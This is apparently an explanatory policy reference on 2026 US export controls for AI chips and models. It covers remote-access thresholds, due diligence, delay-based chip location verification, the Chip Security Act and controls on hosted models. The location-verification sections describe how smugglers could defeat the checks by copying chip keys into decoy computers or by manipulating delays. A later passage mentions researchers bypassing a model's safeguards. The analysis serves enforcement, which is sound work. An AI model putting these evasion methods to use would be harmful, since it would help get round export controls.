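If a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 2,000 H100s to an operator in Norway, and the operator mentions that a Beijing company will rent half of them, the manufacturer has "knowledge" and needs a licence. It may also have knowledge without being told, for example if the Beijing company is paying the deposit, because the EAR count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. But if the manufacturer asks sensible questions and the operator lies convincingly, the manufacturer has probably not broken this rule.

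A seller also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. The EAR's *de minimis* rule often exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of US parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption is not available here when someone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so a data centre with a large Chinese customer may still get a licence. For example, BIS might approve a data centre serving a Chinese carmaker that wants to run its customer service software in Europe, but refuse one serving a developer that wants to train a large model.

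### How many chips reach the threshold

At 15,832 TPP each, 757 H100s or H200s stay within the limit (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96), and one more exceeds it.

Newer chips reach the limit sooner. The GB300 in the table performs about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is about 60,000 (15,000 × 4).

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP | Equipment that holds them |
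|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 | 42 eight-chip servers |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | About 201 | Three 72-chip racks |

Both deals described by the *Wall Street Journal* would exceed the limit. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, they had about 38 million TPP. The 2,300 chips in Indonesia had at least 80 million TPP, even at the B200's slightly lower rating.

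The threshold still leaves room for serious work, since 757 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in perhaps six months. They could also run 58 copies of a trained model with a trillion weights. A lower threshold would prevent this, but it would also cover many Chinese companies that want chips for ordinary business abroad, and BIS has few people to process their applications.

It is not entirely clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Wiley refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If an operator rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies, no single customer is near the limit, but the total is almost 16 million TPP. A cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together until BIS answers the question.

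### Linked data centres

BIS counts "linked data centers" together when it applies the limit. Otherwise, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of ten buildings and stay under the limit in every one. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that operators have networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a cloud company rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP, but together they provide 14.2 million. The company needs a licence if it runs the sites as one system, and probably not if it runs them separately. A large cloud company that moves work freely between countries may therefore have one limit for its whole network.

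This gives Chinese customers a reason to use several small, unrelated operators. Five of them could together provide 3,500 H100s without any one exceeding the limit. Small operators are also the least likely to have experienced compliance staff.

Splitting a training run this way makes it less efficient, because connections between distant buildings are slow. Running a finished model is much easier to split up, since each copy can answer its own users. A developer can also use separate sites for small experiments before a large training run. The aggregation rule therefore limits a single very large training run more effectively than it limits a Chinese developer's other uses of chips.

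### New customers and existing ones

A data centre's customers can change long after it buys its chips. Suppose an operator in Jakarta buys 2,000 H100s for Indonesian banks, one of the banks leaves, and a company in Shenzhen offers to take 1,000 of the chips. The operator now needs its own licence, even though its supplier did nothing wrong. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

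BIS can do this because the EAR treat a change of end use or end user within a country as a transfer. The operator is therefore responsible for getting permission for the new use, even though the servers haven't moved.

A data centre that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If it continues without one, BIS says it will "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS would cut off the data centre's supply of new chips rather than punish it for the existing rental, perhaps because BIS knows its authority over chips already in place is open to dispute.

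As with validated status, the threat is weak against an operator that already has all the chips it needs. The deadline also comes too late to stop work already under way, because 300 servers with eight H100s each could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months.

### Recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, Chinese retailers and social media companies might have had to move services for foreign customers onto other hardware or apply for licences.

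The exemption is hard to police because the same chips can do both kinds of work, and the data centre's operator would see them busy either way. If ByteDance rented 20,000 H100s in Malaysia for video recommendations and used 5% of them to train a chatbot, it would be using 1,000 chips, with a total of 15.8 million TPP, for a purpose the exemption does not cover.

An operator could ask for separate clusters, so that the recommender has its own servers and any other work counts towards the limit. It could also compare the computing power with the service's number of users. Looking at the programs would be of limited help, since companies increasingly build recommender systems from the same kinds of neural network as language models.

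### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The licence requirement for the five diversion-risk countries has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold and applies even when no Chinese customers are involved. A Malaysian company that wants 100 H100s for local hospitals now needs its supplier to get a licence, unless an exception applies.

The need for BIS approval affects renting as well as smuggling, because BIS can attach conditions to a shipment's licence about who may use the chips, including customers well below the threshold. In Norway, by contrast, a shipment would normally need no licence unless the operator's Chinese customers exceeded the threshold, so BIS could not usually set such conditions below it.

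The exemption for US-headquartered companies depends on reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The reports give BIS a record of where the chips went, but only after delivery.

US companies are exempt only from the country requirement. The remote access control still applies if an American cloud company in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a developer in Hangzhou, which makes the exemption easier to defend.

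A notification published by the WTO (2026) shows that Malaysia issues its own export permits under its Strategic Trade Act, which also covers brokering. Malaysian officials can therefore try to stop a suspicious server from leaving the country if BIS has not stopped it from entering.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, and may need to. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's report, told Rogelberg that smuggling networks would probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Washington would find it much harder to list those places as diversion risks, because they include close allies and the home of the chips' main manufacturer.

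A related change affects Chinese companies that design their own chips. When a factory makes an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. The November rule gives designers in countries subject to a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome this presumption, so a Chinese company gains less by ordering through a design firm in Singapore.

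### What a data centre has to find out

BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They have to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country. To apply the rest of the rule, a data centre would also need to know:

- where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
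- whether the customer rents the computing power on to someone else
- how much computing power all such customers use, including at linked sites
- whether a system described as a recommender really is one

The first answer decides whether a customer counts towards the limit, and it can be misleading. A Chinese developer could move its headquarters to Singapore while its engineers stay in Beijing. Or a Chinese citizen could personally own a Singaporean company, which may then have no parent company in China. An operator that investigated ownership and control would discover the connection, but it might still conclude that it did not need a licence.

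A shell company is harder to detect. In the Malaysian case, the data centre's customer was a local company with Malaysian directors. To find a Chinese link in company registers, the operator would have had to trace ownership through the offshore company that owned the customer, and some offshore registers do not reveal owners. The operator would have learned more by asking who was paying, who would log in, and why a new Malaysian company needed 300 servers.

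A suspended BIS rule would help with some of these structures. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains that the rule would extend Entity List restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. For now, a Malaysian joint venture half owned by a listed Chinese company might avoid the Entity List restrictions because it is not listed itself, and avoid the ownership requirement because it has no single parent in China.

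A customer could also split its work among several shell companies in one data centre. Ten of them might each rent 100 H100s, too few to attract attention. But if they were training one model together, their servers would have to exchange enormous amounts of data. The operator runs the network and can see this traffic without reading its contents, so it should easily notice supposedly unrelated customers constantly exchanging data. If the shell companies were only running copies of a finished model, there would be little such traffic, and the operator would have to link them through shared passwords, payment accounts or staff.

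A small data centre may not do any of this voluntarily. Close monitoring costs money and may lose it a good customer, and it profits from not knowing what its customers do as long as BIS cannot prove that the ignorance was deliberate. BIS could help by publishing a minimum set of checks, as it did in January 2025 for the certified data centres, and by auditing a few operators at random.

### Approved companies in the UAE

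The rule also appears to apply to G42 and the other approved recipients in the UAE. The July list lets them receive chips without a licence, but it does not override part 744 of the EAR, which now includes the remote access control. No exemption for the UAE is publicly known.

An exporter can therefore still send G42 any number of chips for G42's own use or for American and Emirati customers. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that G42 will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP from the data centre to Chinese companies. If G42 takes on such customers later, G42 has to apply for the licence.

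About 200 GB300s reach the threshold, less than 0.6% of the 35,000 that the Commerce Department authorised for G42 in November 2025. Under this rule, G42 could rent about 200 to Chinese companies without a licence, although its private commitments to the US government may forbid it.

### Chinese customers of American data centres

The November rule does not apply to chips shipped within the United States, because those shipments are not exports. A Chinese company can still rent thousands of chips from a cloud provider in the United States. ByteDance's estimated 60,000 Blackwell chips in the United States would be at least 180 times the threshold for a foreign data centre.

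Security is one argument for this difference. US courts can order an American data centre to hand over its records, and Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. If the worry is secret military work, it is better to have Chinese developers use chips in Texas than in Johor.

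The argument is much weaker if the worry is competition. A model trained in Texas is as useful to ByteDance as one trained in Malaysia, and ByteDance can download the weights from either place. But some of the American rentals may be unrelated to developing models in China, since ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business.

The new rule could push Chinese customers towards American data centres, which would increase US oversight of them but not reduce their computing power. Congress could close this gap, or BIS could ask Congress for the authority to close it.

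### Reactions to the rule

Singapore gave the clearest response of the five governments. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that two of its ministries were consulting affected companies about the impact on business. The ministries added that they "do not condone" companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. The position is careful because Singapore does not enforce those controls itself but wants to keep its access to the chips. Coverage of the rule includes little about how Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil or China responded.

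John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as an important step. The headline of his statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), overstates the rule's effect, since Chinese companies can still rent chips below the threshold or in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS will still have to interpret the unclear parts and decide the licence applications.

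Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole in it. He is mostly right for a developer training a model, but the difference is important to a government, because a data centre can cut off a tenant in minutes, while nobody in Washington can switch off a server in Shenzhen. Supporters of renting could fairly say that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology without giving them the hardware, although a developer that is cut off still keeps any model it has already downloaded.

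The rule may not reduce renting much. In a report published in early December, after the rule took effect, SemiAnalysis forecast that large Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029, according to Rogelberg. Licences, recommender systems and customers below the threshold could account for some of that growth.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important to the industry. Data centres with existing Chinese customers cannot wait for the outcome, because their own deadline is four weeks after comments close.

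## Checking where chips are: location verification

BIS relies on buyers to tell the truth about where their chips are, and it has few officers to check. Measuring how quickly a chip responds to a server could replace some of that trust. Signals take time to travel, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur as quickly as a chip in Kuala Lumpur can.

### How a server measures distance

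Most current proposals build on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Satellite positioning (GPS) may seem the obvious choice, but the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. They are also easy to fake, and IAPS cites researchers who did it for about $200. It prefers to time an exchange of messages:

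1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which tells it which chip answered.
4. The server converts the time between sending and receiving into a maximum distance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Since the signal has to go there and back:

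maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and the equipment needs time to respond.

IAPS tried this with real network measurements between Japanese and Chinese cities. From Osaka, a signal took 4.665 milliseconds one way to reach a data centre in Tokyo, which gives a maximum distance of 933 km. China is more than 933 km from Osaka, so a chip that responded this quickly could not be there. A signal to Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a maximum of 4,848 km. If a chip registered in Tokyo responded that slowly, an investigator would have a reason to ask why, but the delay would not prove that the chip was in China, because a circle with that radius also includes all of Japan.

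### What a smuggler can fake

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A five-millisecond delay adds 500 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, so it only enlarges the area where the chip could be. A fast reply from a genuine chip is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could be caused by a smuggler, a busy network or a bad route. BIS would have to set a time limit and treat any chip that kept missing it as unverified.

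Systems that estimate a more exact position are easier to fool. IAPS describes an experiment in which attackers delayed some replies more than others and moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmark servers shifted the estimated position by about 700 km.

A private fibre line can also make a chip appear closer than it is if the system estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. Signals in fibre cannot exceed 200 km per millisecond, but a radio or laser link might. A cautious verifier could assume 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, so a 10-millisecond round trip would place the chip within 1,500 km. But many chips that are where their owners say they are would then fail the check, perhaps more than half by IAPS's rough estimate.

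Server placement matters as much as speed. Steppe Compute, the imaginary company outside Almaty, is roughly 250 km from China. A landmark in Tashkent would be useless for checking its chips, because even the fastest possible reply from Almaty could also have come from China. Tashkent is about 660 km from Almaty but only a little over 400 km from the Chinese border. With a landmark in Almaty, any reply faster than about 2.5 milliseconds would rule out China. Chips in Malaysia are much easier to check. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Johor, is more than 1,900 km away, so a server in Singapore could accept a reply that took 19 milliseconds.

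The secret key is the weakest point. If Steppe's engineers copied the key out of a chip, they could install it in a cheap computer in Almaty and send the chip to China. The computer would answer every challenge on time, and the server would measure the computer's location instead of the chip's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips.

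Researchers have also tried to recognise chips without a key, using tiny manufacturing differences that affect each chip's behaviour. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) tested this in 480 runs on 24 rented H200s. Runs on the same chip mostly resembled each other and differed from those on other chips, though a chip's results occasionally varied a lot. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal to circle the world several times, so a fingerprint can help confirm which chip is responding but cannot measure distance by itself.

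### Field tests

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes that prototype as rudimentary.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented machines with AI chips and timed the connections from these machines to measuring points in known places. They then checked whether the timings fitted the location the provider claimed, and whether they fitted a set of false locations elsewhere in the world.

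| Machine | Measuring points used | Tightest limit from one point | Distance from the claimed site | False locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Continental accuracy only | Rejected nine but not Reykjavik |
| V100 (an older Nvidia chip) | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | Rejected all 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | Rejected all 11 |

A measuring point near the B200 responded in 0.79 milliseconds. The researchers discarded a 169th point whose result was physically impossible, probably because its owner had registered the wrong location.

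An error of 44 km, or even 270 km, is small enough to tell Malaysia from China. But the operators were not trying to cheat, and the network tests timed replies from the host machine, not from the AI chip inside it. A dishonest operator could have put an ordinary computer at that address. The researchers propose to link the host machine to the chip with a fingerprint of the chip, which they tested separately.

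Earlier studies of ordinary networked computers found errors of around 100 km in Europe and the United States, according to an unsigned design paper also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Both have dense, fast networks, so errors may be larger in the places that matter most for smuggling. IAPS mentions an average round-trip time of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, which are less than 900 km apart. For that time, the formula gives 35,600 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth. The best next test would be a trial in Southeast Asia with a team paid to cheat.

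### Comparison with inspections, audits and reports

Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways to check on exported chips. The table combines their findings with the practices described earlier, including the usage reports that validated end users would send BIS.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Every chip that is switched on and connected | Chips that have moved or stopped answering | A stolen key |
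| On-site inspection | High, because officers have to travel | A sample of chips at a few sites | Missing chips, fake servers, suspicious premises | Advance warning |
| Live video inspection | Moderate | More sites than officers could visit | Missing chips | Staged rooms and fake video |
| Serial-number audit of shipping records | Low | A sample of sales | Records that do not match | Forged papers |
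| Random return of a chip | Moderate, including secure storage at embassies | A sample from all registered chips | Missing chips | Swapped labels, or a chip rushed back from China |
| Usage report | Low for BIS | The customers and work an operator lists | Unexpected customers or amounts of computing power | A false report |

At the top estimate, the servers would cost about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget, and the chipmakers might pay for them. The estimate assumes 100 to 500 servers, whereas in 2024 IAPS expected a few dozen to be enough, at a total cost below $1 million for several years. The cost therefore depends heavily on how many border regions the network covers closely. Both estimates come from people connected with the same institute, but CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, also finds the cost feasible, though "non-trivial".

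The delay-based check would be especially useful against replicas like those in the Supermicro case, because an empty box has no key to sign with. That case also shows how far people may go to fool a visitor. Avellar and Grunewald note that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection.

An alternative is to require random returns. BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a US embassy or similar office. If a tenth of an operator's chips were missing, 22 requests would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 older and newer Nvidia chips. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours, so a 48-hour deadline may leave enough time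 to bring back a smuggled chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, while CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than delay-based checks.

A chip without power can't respond to a challenge, so the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong without the electricity to run them would have been mostly invisible to this system. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments of servers they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report relayed by SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). That works for selected shipments, but someone has to install each tracker, and smugglers may find it.

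A failure to respond is more informative when the chip was already running, though chips also break. At the 0.45% replacement rate, an operator with 35,000 chips would replace about 160 a year. If 3,000 stopped responding in one week, BIS would know to send its officer to that operator. CSET recommends combining delay-based checks for all chips with physical inspections to follow up leads.

### The Chip Security Act

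Congress may soon require some form of location check. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* legislative record on wtfvote.us.

The bill is now part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day, before a final vote in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites Bloomberg as saying Congress was on track to pass it within days. It had not become law as of 9 December, and the negotiators may have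 changed details of the March version.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The original bill allowed only 180 days. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable. The committee's version would also make chipmakers report possible diversion and have the Commerce Department study further security methods (Washington Examiner, *Pass the Chip Security Act*).

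The March version does not require delay-based checks, despite its reputation as a tracking law. The Commerce Department could choose those checks, periodic inspections, or statements from companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, let a US-headquartered company certify that it still controlled all its chips. If Commerce relied mainly on such certificates, the law would add another company promise to a system that already has many.

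The bill describes the inspections as "periodic". Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that an operator that knows when an inspector will come can prepare for the visit. Commerce could fix this in its own rules by choosing the dates at random.

CSET recommends that BIS first let companies try different methods and then decide whether to require one. It also wants a single organisation to keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise the duty to report a missing chip could fall on the person who smuggled it.

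### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has software that can estimate where its chips are. The optional service, announced in December 2025 and now called Fleet Intelligence, also lets data centre operators monitor their chips' temperature, power use and performance. It estimates location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs, according to *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and to publish the source code so that outside researchers could examine it.

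A smuggler can decline to install an optional service. Nvidia has also avoided presenting the software as an enforcement tool. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia confirmed the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

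Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had described the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" is fair for a worldwide system that has to resist cheating, but "infeasible" is hard to reconcile with the H100 demonstration and a product that already estimates location.

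If BIS relied on this software, Nvidia would be checking whether its own customers had broken the rules. CSET proposes avoiding this conflict of interest by having an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the servers.

### Objections and replies

Some companies may not want a foreign government to know where their chips are. The loss of privacy is small for a commercial data centre, since BIS often already has its address and a reading accurate to 44 km adds little. A government with a secret site has more to lose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests letting the chip work out its own position and report only that it is in a permitted area. It also warns that a landmark very close to a chip could locate it precisely.

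Security is a more serious concern. Firewalls usually block the outside messages that the check needs. Operators would have to let them through, and any new connection gives attackers another possible way in. The risk is manageable if the software can only sign a challenge and has no access to the customer's data. Publishing the code, as Nvidia plans to do, would let others confirm these limits.

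A broader criticism, published by Tech Policy Press, is that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers, often within complicated infrastructure. This is a good argument against tracking every box through every warehouse, but a much weaker one against occasionally checking running chips, since checking a million of them once a day would take only about 12 challenges per second.

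Another concern is that location checks could reduce sales. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership in AI. Buyers who dislike tracking might choose Huawei, though limits on Chinese chip production make that less likely, as they do in the UAE. Location checks could also increase sales if they gave BIS enough confidence to relax its licence requirements. A Malaysian hospital, for example, might prefer a chip that responds to a daily location check over a long wait for a licence.

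China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain "backdoors" that could give the United States access, according to The Decoder. Nvidia says its chips have neither backdoors nor kill switches. A delay-based check needs neither, because the chip only has to identify itself. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, goes further and claims that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the sentence it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geographical lock, so Nvidia could still add one, or another law could require one.

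American politicians' proposals also give some basis for Chinese suspicion. When Foster first described his plans to Reuters in May 2025, he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. IAPS discusses future chips that regulators could disable or slow down if they were in the wrong place. A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that a location check would be the first step towards remote control.

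Finally, millions of advanced chips are already in use. Some could join the system through a software update, since the H100 can already prove its identity, but nobody can force smugglers in China to install it. The March version of the bill would probably cover an old chip only when someone re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. BIS could reach more old chips by denying new ones to operators whose existing chips did not respond to location checks, but this would work only on operators who still wanted to buy.

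Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher on CSET's study, told Marketplace that location checks could deter smugglers. Even an imperfect check would raise their costs, because they would have to extract keys, maintain decoy computers or do without Nvidia's updates. A government could probably afford that for a cluster it badly wanted, but a trader reselling a few servers might decide the profit was no longer worth the trouble.

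### The right place and the wrong user

A chip's location does not show who is using it. The Indonesian telecoms company that bought 32 racks for the Shanghai developer INF Tech could have passed every check in this section. The racks were supposed to be in Indonesia, and a landmark server in Jakarta would have kept confirming that they were there while engineers in Shanghai trained their models on them.

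For this reason, the unsigned design paper does not cover cloud customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose separate audits, in which an outside examiner would check how much computing power a cloud provider gave each customer. An auditor in Jakarta could have discovered that one customer had all 32 racks, but would still have needed to learn who owned that customer and what it was training.

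## Access to model weights and hosted models

A location check works for chips because a chip can be in only one place at a time. Model weights are a file that can be copied without moving the original, so an inspector could find everything in order while a copy ran in another country. A thief could carry even a model with a trillion weights on a pocket-sized drive.

Most customers use a hosted model, which stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, so they never receive the weights. They send questions and receive answers, often through an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the model. The developer can monitor the requests and stop answering them at any time. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off its two newest models for every user in the world. No government could shut off chips it had already let a company import. But a customer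 that loses access to a hosted model keeps the answers it has received, and it may have used them to train its own model.

### The control on weights

BIS first tried to control model weights in January 2025, when its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) added a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. The control started at 10²⁶ training operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That is ten times the example training run used throughout this reference and would take 4,000 H100s about a year.

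An exporter needed a licence to send these weights to a broad set of countries. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could use a licence exception instead, unless the destination was under an arms embargo. BIS also set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced US models abroad. It extended the control to some weights that foreign developers produced on American chips, so a developer could not avoid it just by training in a country such as Malaysia.

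The American control exempted open weights, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The second exemption was sensible, since blocking a model's export does little good if the buyer can download a better one, but it let a Chinese company narrow the control by publishing the weights of a strong model. The fixed threshold was also weak because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

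The control also affected cloud companies. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a warning sign that BIS added for US cloud providers that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and hand over the weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* interprets this as a restriction on training models for Chinese customers. The restriction would have been especially relevant to the chips ByteDance rents in the United States, which the November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover.

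BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the control on weights was never tested in practice. The November 2026 rule then removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster confirms.

### What the law still covers

No export classification currently covers model weights specifically. Unpublished weights probably still fall under the EAR's general rules, as most unpublished American technology does. If so, a developer would need a licence to send them to most companies on the Entity List, or to anyone it knew would use them for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. The EAR mostly do not apply to published technology, so these limits end once a developer publishes the weights.

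BIS can also tell a company that a particular export needs a licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has often used such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. The letters are private and take effect without a public rule, so a company can face a licence requirement that its competitors don't know about.

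Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a much broader one on 12 June 2026. It covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model and which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

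The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. An online service usually has a customer's email address and payment card details, but neither proves citizenship.

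Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers can easily check it by running the same tests on Kimi. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often.

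Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactive work on security. Anthropic also committed to give the government early access to its most capable models for testing and to report serious safeguard failures quickly.

The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gave the government a factual reason to worry about such users. But Anthropic had already banned customers in China, so the provision was never meant to cover most of the people who lost access. An American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

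The letter also treated access to a hosted model as an export, contrary to BIS's published opinions on cloud services. The withdrawal probably made a court ruling less likely, so whether such access is an export remains an open question. BIS avoided relying on this theory in its November rule on remote access.

### Who decides now

The developer makes most of the decisions, including which countries to serve, which customers to refuse and who gets its strongest models. The government can still influence these choices without a licence requirement, because developers now know it could send another letter at any time.

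A US executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing powerful models. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the government had approved, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI itself said only that it had shared the partners' names with the government. The public got access 13 days later, after the first clearance of a US frontier model through a government access process, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.

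Calling the process "voluntary" overstates how much choice developers have, since one reportedly refused to wait and lost its foreign market for almost three weeks. The process may still be better than requiring a formal licence for every release, because a developer and government testers can settle a technical problem in days. But a foreign customer has no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to, whereas with chips, a Malaysian bank can at least find out that a shipment needs a licence.

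### The laboratories' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access by country, and Anthropic also restricts it by ownership. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it does not support, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries, and that Chinese law could force them to share data or help the intelligence services.

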